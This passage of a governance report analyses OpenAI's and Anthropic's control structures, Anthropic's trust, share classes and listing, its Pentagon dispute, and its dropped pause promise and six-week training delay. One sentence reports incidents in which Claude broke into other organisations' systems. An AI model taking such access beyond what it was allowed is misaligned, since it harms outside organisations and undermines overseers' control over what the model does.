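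Suing the Foundation alongside the company it controls makes sense if Bonta thinks the Foundation shares the blame. It also puts the SSC in an awkward position, because if the committee now wrote a frank report on what went wrong in July, Bonta could try to use it as evidence against the Foundation. The complaint already contains a warning about losing control of AI that matches a sentence in Christiano's statement word for word, although Bonta attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees.

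### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's right to appoint the PBC's directors should survive the listing because it comes from the Foundation's Class N stock. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both this right and the SSC's contract will continue.

Selling new shares would slightly weaken the Foundation's ability to stop other stockholders from removing a PBC director. With its current stake of about 23%, it can block a removal unless roughly 87% of the other shares support it. If a listing reduced the stake to 20%, support from about 83% of the other shares would be enough.

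Listing on a national exchange would make it much easier for OpenAI's shareholders to sue over the directors' duty to balance interests. They now need a 2% stake, worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in June. After a listing, a $2 million stake would be enough, as it is now at Anthropic.

A listing would also force OpenAI to disclose more. Anthropic had to explain its special voting shares in its prospectus, and OpenAI would have to do the same for Class N stock. It might have to publish the SSC's contract, which would show what the committee can approve or refuse.

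According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition of critics called EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing and to review whether the Foundation's board is independent enough. The listing itself may not be among the changes that require 21 days' notice to him.

The agreements cannot protect the Foundation from the pressure of a public share price. If the SSC halted a major release, investors could react within minutes, and employees would immediately see how much money the decision had cost them. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had one share sale at stake, but after a listing many of them would own stock they could ordinarily sell on any trading day.

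## Who controls Anthropic under its trust and special shares?

Two small groups choose Anthropic's directors, whereas the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has enough votes to elect the other three. The investors who bought about $94 billion of stock in Anthropic's November 2026 listing cannot outvote either group.

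### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic first planned a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which it wrote into investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, and this led to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as the company. According to Anthropic, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests with its public mission and the interests of people it affects. The trustees therefore cannot disregard profit, which OpenAI's directors are required to do when they decide safety questions.

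The trust has seats for five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. A Delaware trust institution acts as an additional trustee, but only for narrow administrative tasks that keep the trust under Delaware law.

The trustees' main power comes from Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explain that the trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It said it delayed this because young companies often work best with simple governance and because an experimental structure might need correcting. The board has since grown to seven. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic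 After the IPO* that the trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026, well before the deadline.

### What the trustees can find out and stop

Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the charter in force before the listing and gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the shares.

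Advance notice gives the trustees time to act, but no veto. To stop a transfer, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only in this indirect way. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, notes that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a model release itself.

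The trustees have a better right to information than OpenAI's board had in 2023. Under an agreement with Anthropic, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. But the trustees have to know what to ask for, and they depend on the company for the answer.

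If the trustees neglect the trust's purpose, the company can sue, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public or a state attorney general. The people who can sue are therefore mostly those who would lose money if the trustees were too cautious. But a plaintiff would have to show that the trustees had broken the trust's terms, and showing that a decision cost the company money would not be enough.

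### The listing and the five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its first public prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) raised the number to 980 million and set the price at $83. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares.

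Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Demand was strong enough to raise both the price and the size of the sale, so the warning evidently did not deter many of them.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
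|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total while Class F exists | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors; no general votes | None |
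| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

General votes are those on matters put to stockholders as a whole. Class N stock usually becomes Class A when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. The buyer therefore gets votes that the seller lacked, but the converted shares only divide the same 49.9% among more holders.

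Amazon and Google are among the largest owners without general votes. Zinner, citing the final prospectus (Form 424B4), puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%, before the banks' extra shares slightly diluted them. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock privately at the time of the listing. They included Google, the chip designers NVIDIA and AMD, and Microsoft, which also has a large stake in OpenAI.

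These companies still have influence, because Anthropic depends on several of them for chips, computing capacity and financing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and missed such a target, it could lose money it was counting on. Zinner rightly adds that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in November 2023 either, and its job offers still did much to defeat the board.

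### How the votes work out

The single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general votes, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The Class A shares together carry the remaining 49.9%, so an investor with 10% of the Class A votes has 4.99% of the total. Even if every Class A holder voted the same way, they would lose to the Class F share by 0.2 percentage points.

The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them control its votes. Those four can elect three directors and pass or defeat ordinary stockholder proposals. They can also block a merger or a charter change if it needs a general vote, but they cannot pass one alone, because the board must approve it first and the trust elects most of the board. They have no vote on the trust's four seats.

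The founders can give away most of their Anthropic equity and keep this power. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of it, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. At most companies that give founders extra votes, control depends more on wealth, because the votes are attached to shares the founders own and they lose votes as they sell or donate those shares.

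If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the proposal passes with 60% overall. An investor with 10% of the Class A votes then has the same effect as one with 10% of all votes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore give public investors more power than usual, though the founders would still vote their own Class A shares.

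Fewer people are needed to control the Class F share as founders leave, because only the remaining founders are counted. Three can decide if five remain, and if only three remain, two can control a majority of the general votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

The new structure also ended investors' control of a board seat. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it gave later investors that seat so that their views would be represented. Immediately before the listing, according to loops, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital held that seat, while common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president. The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders can choose who sits in the one that investors used to control.

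The trust has a majority on the board only if it fills its seats. In late October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He and the other two directors not chosen by the trust could therefore have outvoted the trust's three while the seat was empty.

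### Why give the founders a majority?

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking stockholders to approve the founders' special share. The company explained that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

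Giving founders extra votes has become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed slightly. This may help explain why investors accept such terms. But the terms may not cause the better returns, because founders of promising companies are in a stronger position to demand them. The data also don't measure whether founders protect a public mission.

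The founders' share helps protect the mission by stopping a hostile buyer or a group of impatient funds from taking three board seats or voting to drop the public benefit form. But it also carries a risk to the mission. The trust was supposed to make directors answer to people with no financial interest in the company, and each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the listing price. The founders' pledges reduce the personal gain they can expect from a higher share price, but do not remove it.

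### How employees can overrule the trust

The trust does not have an entirely free choice of its four directors. One of them is a "designated" director, and the board can send the trust's decisions about that seat to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), summarising a report by TechCrunch, describes the procedure:

1. The trust chooses someone for the designated seat, or decides to remove the person in it without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct.
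2. The board's nominating and governance committee considers the decision. If it approves, the decision takes effect.
3. If the committee refuses, the question goes to the employees.
4. If the employees side with the committee, they override the trust. If they side with the trust, its decision presumably stands.

The employees appear to vote through their Class E stock, which the co-founders do not hold. As described, employees vote only on the trust's decision, so they could reject its candidate but not install their own. The procedure does not cover the trust's other three seats.

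The trust can choose three of the seven directors without anyone's approval, and the founders can choose three. The seventh, the designated director, would have the deciding vote if the trust and the founders disagreed about something fundamental. The trust therefore elects a majority of the board only when the committee accepts its choice for that seat or the employees support it.

The founders also have a voice in whether to challenge the trust, because Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the voting power for electing directors. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's control thus allows a founder to sit on the committee that can contest the trust's decisions. A board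 can usually change its committees' members, so the trust-elected directors, if united, might be able to replace her, but they would need the designated director's vote.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is nearly true of the designated seat, if the rest of the nominating committee agrees with the founders. But it overstates their power over the whole structure, because nothing in the procedure lets them remove the trust's other directors.

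TechCrunch noted that Anthropic seems to have written into its rules the employee power that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. A vote has advantages over a threat of mass resignation because the company can keep operating during it, the trustees know in advance whom they must persuade, and employees who disagree with their colleagues can do so privately if the ballot is secret. OpenAI's directors gave their staff almost no evidence for their decision, a mistake Anthropic's trustees would have good reason to avoid.

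Employees still have a financial interest when they vote. Class E stock pays nothing, but employees commonly own ordinary shares as well, and after the listing they can see the value of those shares every day. If the trust wanted a designated director who favoured slowing down, employees could be choosing between the mission and a large part of their savings. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its position on safety, so their vote is hard to predict. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift argues that employees with equity push mission-bound companies towards profit, which would suggest pessimism.

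### Changing or ending the trust

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to make important changes to the trust. The trustees could agree on them with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. The second route should therefore have closed in February 2026. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe". The required majority was to rise as the trust's power grew, but the company did not publish the figures.

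The prospectus has supplied much of the missing information. 凤凰网 reports that the trust will continue until 85% of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until it withdraws with the board's approval. Holders of slightly more than 15% of those shares can therefore block a vote to end it. If the threshold counts all shares, not just those voted, small investors who never vote would also help preserve the trust.

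The founders' own shares may be almost enough to block such a vote. Lichtenberg reports that the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the fund hold roughly a third of the company in Class N stock, which leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares. The seven founders hold 240 million shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion together, which is around 15% of Class A. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that investors could hardly use the failsafe today against the founders' wishes.

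While the founders keep their shares, the trustees therefore have little to fear from investors alone, which qualifies Jesse Fried's prediction that trustees would retreat from any plan investors strongly disliked. They have more to fear from investors and founders acting together. Once the founders have given away 80% of their shares, they would hold only about 3% of Class A, so the trustees' protection would depend on whoever received or bought the rest. Rijo notes that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, so a gift does not always transfer the vote.

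The trust could block a simpler way around it, which is to amend the company's charter so that Class T stock elects fewer directors. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock a separate vote on amendments that would harm its rights. The earlier charter also required the trust's consent before anyone could convert Class T into ordinary stock. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote does not override these protections, because Class T votes separately.

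### What happens when the founders leave

The founders can choose to give up their control starting ten years after the listing, and they lose it automatically once the number of them still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Class T stock has no expiry date, so Anthropic expects the trust's control to outlast the founders'. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

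Without the Class F share, Class A holders would have all the general votes. An investor with 10% of Class A would then have 10% of those votes instead of 4.99%, and public investors could elect three directors against any founder's wishes. The trust would still elect the other four.

KSL reports that the board would also become "staggered" at that point. The directors would be split into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election in any year. Staggered boards were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have moved to electing all directors annually because investors prefer it.

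The effect would be greatest if Class T stock had disappeared as well. Stockholders would then elect all seven directors, perhaps in groups of two, two and three. A hostile buyer would need four seats for a majority but could win at most three in one year, so it would need at least two annual meetings to take control through elections. Stockholders can also normally remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. The delay would give the board, regulators or a rival bidder time to respond, but a patient buyer would still eventually take control.

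Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission obtains the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but this protection is weak because the new holder could choose most of the directors who interpret those provisions.

### Are the trustees independent?

Critics have long objected that Anthropic chose the people who are supposed to check it. The company's board, which included founders, selected the first five trustees. Anthropic answered that it had spent a year searching for and interviewing people who understood AI's risks and had shown good judgment. Trustees later began choosing their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compared to how the boards of hospitals and other nonprofits choose members.

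Much of this objection is now out of date. Only one of the first five trustees was still serving at the listing: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, so with four in office, three must agree.

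The company still has a part in choosing new trustees. In 2023 the trustees had to consult its directors and chief executive about appointments, and under the 2026 prospectus they must give the nominating committee advance notice. Consultation can be sensible, because a trustee who cannot work with the company will learn little from it. But trustees who hear the company's opinion before choosing their successors may avoid candidates it would find difficult, even if no one uses a veto.

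The one-year terms may also influence trustees, because a trustee stays only if the others renew the appointment. This makes trustees accountable to one another, as the lawyers intended, but could discourage a trustee from dissenting alone.

Mowshowitz instead objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The prospectus says the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, and the original trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the four trustees at the listing is known mainly for AI safety work. The lack of a specialist matters less than it would at OpenAI, where the committee reviews individual models. Anthropic's trustees choose directors, and experience of running institutions helps with that. But they also have to judge whether those directors are handling AI risks well, and without a specialist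 they would have to rely on outside advice or on the company.

### How much is still secret?

On 7 October 2026, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor the voting agreement was public. The trust agreement sets out how the trust works. In the voting agreement, stockholders, apparently including the trust, agree on how they will use their votes. Such an agreement could in principle commit the trust to appoint certain kinds of directors, and outsiders could not check whether it did. The earlier charter contained no way for other stockholders to override the trust, so loops inferred that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement.

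The prospectus answered the most important of these questions a few weeks later. It disclosed the 85% threshold, the special treatment of the designated director and the rules for appointing trustees. Outsiders can now describe fairly precisely how someone could defeat the trust, which they could not do in 2023.

A prospectus summary can leave out important details of the agreements, however, such as conditions on the trustees' right to information or exactly which stockholders can sue the trustees. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus in October, but as of early December it was unconfirmed whether they included the trust agreement and the voting agreement. The voting agreement may no longer matter, since voting agreements among a private company's stockholders usually end when it lists, but the trust agreement will matter for as long as the trust exists.

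## Has Anthropic's structure changed what the company does?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has used its main power, appointing directors, but as far as is publicly known it has never removed a director, overruled Anthropic's managers or openly disagreed with them. The company has still made some decisions that cost it money for the sake of its mission, and others that weakened its earlier safety promises. The founders' own views explain each of these decisions at least as well as the legal structure does.

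### Whom the trust has appointed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, joins the board |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins the board |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, joins the trust |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joins the trust; Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, two of the first trustees, leave |
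| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joins the board |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins the board |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves the board |
| July 2026 | Anthropic announces that Ben Bernanke has joined the trust |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves the trust to become an Anthropic executive |
| October 2026 | The physicist Christopher Stubbs joins the trust |

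When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston found that this majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May and left three directors on each side. loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in late October. The trustees needed nobody's permission to start looking for a successor, so either they searched slowly or they saw no urgent need for the majority they had waited three years to get.

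Outsiders could not be sure which four directors the trust had chosen. Anthropic credited the trust when it announced Kreps's appointment, but not when it announced Liddell's in February. By elimination, loops concluded that Liddell must hold one of the trust's seats. Kingston thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, as one of the trust's directors. Liddell probably does hold a trust seat, because common stockholders elected both Amodeis before the listing. Outsiders should not have had to guess, since choosing directors is the only power the trust is known to have used.

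All four appointees have held senior posts at large companies, and none is known mainly for work on AI risk. Narasimhan's experience is arguably the most relevant, since drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before they can sell it. When Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment in 2024, it also said that Luke Muehlhauser, a director with closer ties to the AI safety field, was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research.

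### From AI safety to public affairs

The trust has changed in a similar way. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher among the first trustees, left in 2024. When Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment, the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, said the trust needed leaders who understood competition between nations. Bernanke brought expertise in economics, and Stubbs experience in running large scientific projects.

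Kingston accepts that this group may cover foreign policy and economic disruption well, but thinks it is weaker on the risk of losing control of AI. He notes in the group's favor that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The endorsement shows that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but not that he could judge whether Anthropic's tests for it are any good.

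The trust also had only three trustees for most of the first half of 2026, and it has not filled all five seats since.

Cuéllar had been an Anthropic trustee for little more than six months when the company made him its first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) linked the new job to the company's disputes with the US government. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Cuéllar's seat was still vacant in October. Trustees may not own Anthropic stock, but that rule evidently did not stop him from taking a senior job at the company. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee.

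The trustees also advise the company they oversee. Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. That work may teach him a lot about the business, but it could also make him feel more like a colleague than a supervisor.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive public stand was probably its refusal to let the US military use Claude without assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions and named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets it exclude a supplier from defence work.

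Courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal court in California ruled against one designation in August 2026, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

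Anthropic lost military business, had to fight two lawsuits, and antagonized a government that also regulates it. It could probably have avoided all this by dropping two conditions. The loss did not cripple the company, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. But Anthropic could not have known that when the dispute began early in the year.

The trust probably did not force this decision, because the directors it had chosen were not yet a majority. The founders' special voting share did not exist yet either. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status may have helped a little, since the board could count the people under surveillance among those whose interests it had to weigh. But an ordinary board could have reached the same result by arguing that such uses would damage the company's reputation and drive away staff. The simplest explanation is that Dario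 Amodei and the other founders believed in the limits and were willing to accept the consequences.

### Dropping the promise to pause

In the same months, Anthropic gave up a promise that could have cost it far more. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, the first version in September 2023 committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment and introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

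The company's reason was its view, summarised in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that rivals will take whatever a restrained company gives up. If Anthropic stopped and nobody else did, less careful developers might produce equally dangerous models.

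That is a reasonable argument against ever making the promise, but a weaker one for dropping it, because the competition already existed in 2023. The potential cost of keeping the promise had grown, however. The blog post puts Anthropic's value at around $4 billion when it made the commitment, and investors valued the company at $965 billion three months after it dropped the commitment. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic was close to having to pause, so nobody can say how much money the change saved, if any.

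The policy had required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, so the trustees should have had a chance to object, but no account of their advice is public. By then the trustees were a global health executive, a security expert and a former judge, none of whom specialized in AI safety.

The PBC form did not protect the promise either. The promise was in a company policy, not the certificate of incorporation, so the board could drop it without stockholder approval.

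Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made a related complaint in October 2026. He said Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on models used internally, alongside its main safety policy (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei defended both the framework and the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

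### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do.

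Self-improving AI here means models that design and train better successors without human guidance. Anthropic has given its critics plenty of evidence that it is moving toward this. Mowshowitz, who read the main parts of the prospectus closely, describes "closing the loop" of AI improving AI as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if it didn't do this. Calvin noted that Claude already led 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Only weeks before the prospectus, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

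Amodei had answered much of this in October, in a public reply to Calvin. He said that much of the criticism was aimed at Anthropic's basic strategy, the "race to the top". He described the company's computing deals and its use of AI in research as ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money in the past year, including its support for California's AI safety law, its strict filters against biological weapons, and its clash with the Pentagon. He accepted that the company could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress that blamed "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems.

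In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an example of how the race to the top works. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

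This reply makes Anthropic's position consistent only if its influence on rivals outweighs the speed it adds. Amodei's evidence is mainly his own experience of recruiting. CA23 (2026) concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical essay, that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's standard of safety is too low. So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who chooses to build such a dangerous technology has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary.

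Anthropic's legal structure does not give anyone an easy way to settle whether the company is developing AI too quickly. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, so the trustees are not failing in their duty merely because development is fast. To slow it down, they would have to conclude that the speed had become irresponsible, then persuade or replace the directors who disagreed.

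### The six-week delay

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, the model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

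Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 had estimated the day before that Anthropic would have a lead of less than a month when it most needed one. If that estimate is right, a full six-week stop could erase that lead.

But Anthropic did not fully stop. Its researchers kept working on better methods, which they can use when pretraining begins. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore expects the delay to make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model gives a median effect of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

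The estimate covers only timing. If the extra weeks prevent someone from stealing the model, they could be worth far more than three days. The forecast also suggests that six weeks may be a smaller commercial sacrifice than it sounds, for the same reason that the safety gain from slowing down is small.

Amodei announced a second measure that may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that maintaining this wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

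Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false public claim. Neither had inside information, and Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to check the claim.

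Investors did not seem to mind the six weeks much. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85. This is weak evidence, both because it is one morning's price and because the essay also contained proposals that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

Amodei wrote only that "we" had decided on the delay, not whether the board had voted or the trustees had asked for it. The founders controlled most general votes by then, so they had little to fear from angry investors. But the decision also matches what Amodei had been arguing for since September. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so nobody outside can hold the company to a commitment to slow down, though it can still do so when its leaders want to.

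### What Anthropic told investors about profit

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its prospectus that it has a duty to balance their returns against its mission. Mowshowitz titles one part of his commentary "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but he thinks the company played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In October, he also read the filing as ruling out any slowing of the frontier unless the whole industry slowed too. The November delay went somewhat further than that reading allowed.

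Someone who bought shares after reading such warnings would find it hard to claim later that a costly safety decision had surprised them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said the duty to balance might lead some investors to pay less for the stock, though demand at the listing was strong.

The filing is much more definite about what Anthropic owes its suppliers. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic must pay under these contracts even if a safety problem delays its next model, and it has no comparable contract requiring it to hold a model back. It can afford a six-week delay but might not be able to afford a year-long pause.

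Competition could also put less visible pressure on Anthropic. A Cornell professor of technology policy told Ortutay that Chinese open models may answer questions that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse, and wondered whether the American companies would then relax their limits. Anthropic could do that through many small changes, none large enough to come before the trustees.

### What one company can show

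Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the trust, called it a "modest experiment". Its results are hard to interpret because the founders already wanted to pursue the mission before they created the trust. If the founders and trustees agree, the company will behave the same way whether or not the trust has any power.

The absence of any known conflict has several possible explanations. The trustees may be passive, or they may trust the managers. Or they may have influence that outsiders cannot see, since the company has to tell them in advance about some important decisions, and managers may avoid proposing things the trustees would oppose. Publishing the trustees' advice on a few past decisions, such as the end of the promise to pause, would help distinguish between these explanations.

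OpenAI is a rough comparison. It had a quite different structure but also briefly slowed its training in August 2026, although only after a serious incident. Both companies faced similar technical problems and public alarm, which could explain much of what they did without reference to their charters.

Government pressure also makes this question harder to answer. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, discusses a federal order that month suspending Anthropic's two most powerful models. It points out that outsiders can't easily distinguish such an order from a voluntary pause, because customers lose access to the models either way.

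The founders' special share is too new to explain anything the company did before November. So far it has protected people who say they want to go more slowly, but it would protect them just as well if they changed their minds. The trust would face its first real test if the founders wanted to release a profitable model and the directors chosen by the trust wanted to stop them. The public might learn of that disagreement only if the losing side decided to talk about it.

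## Which other AI companies have adopted such forms, and which have dropped them?

Most leading AI developers are ordinary companies. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists the legal forms of eight, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have a public benefit form. Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are for-profit companies or parts of them. The eighth, Elon Musk's xAI, was a benefit corporation for about a year before dropping the status.

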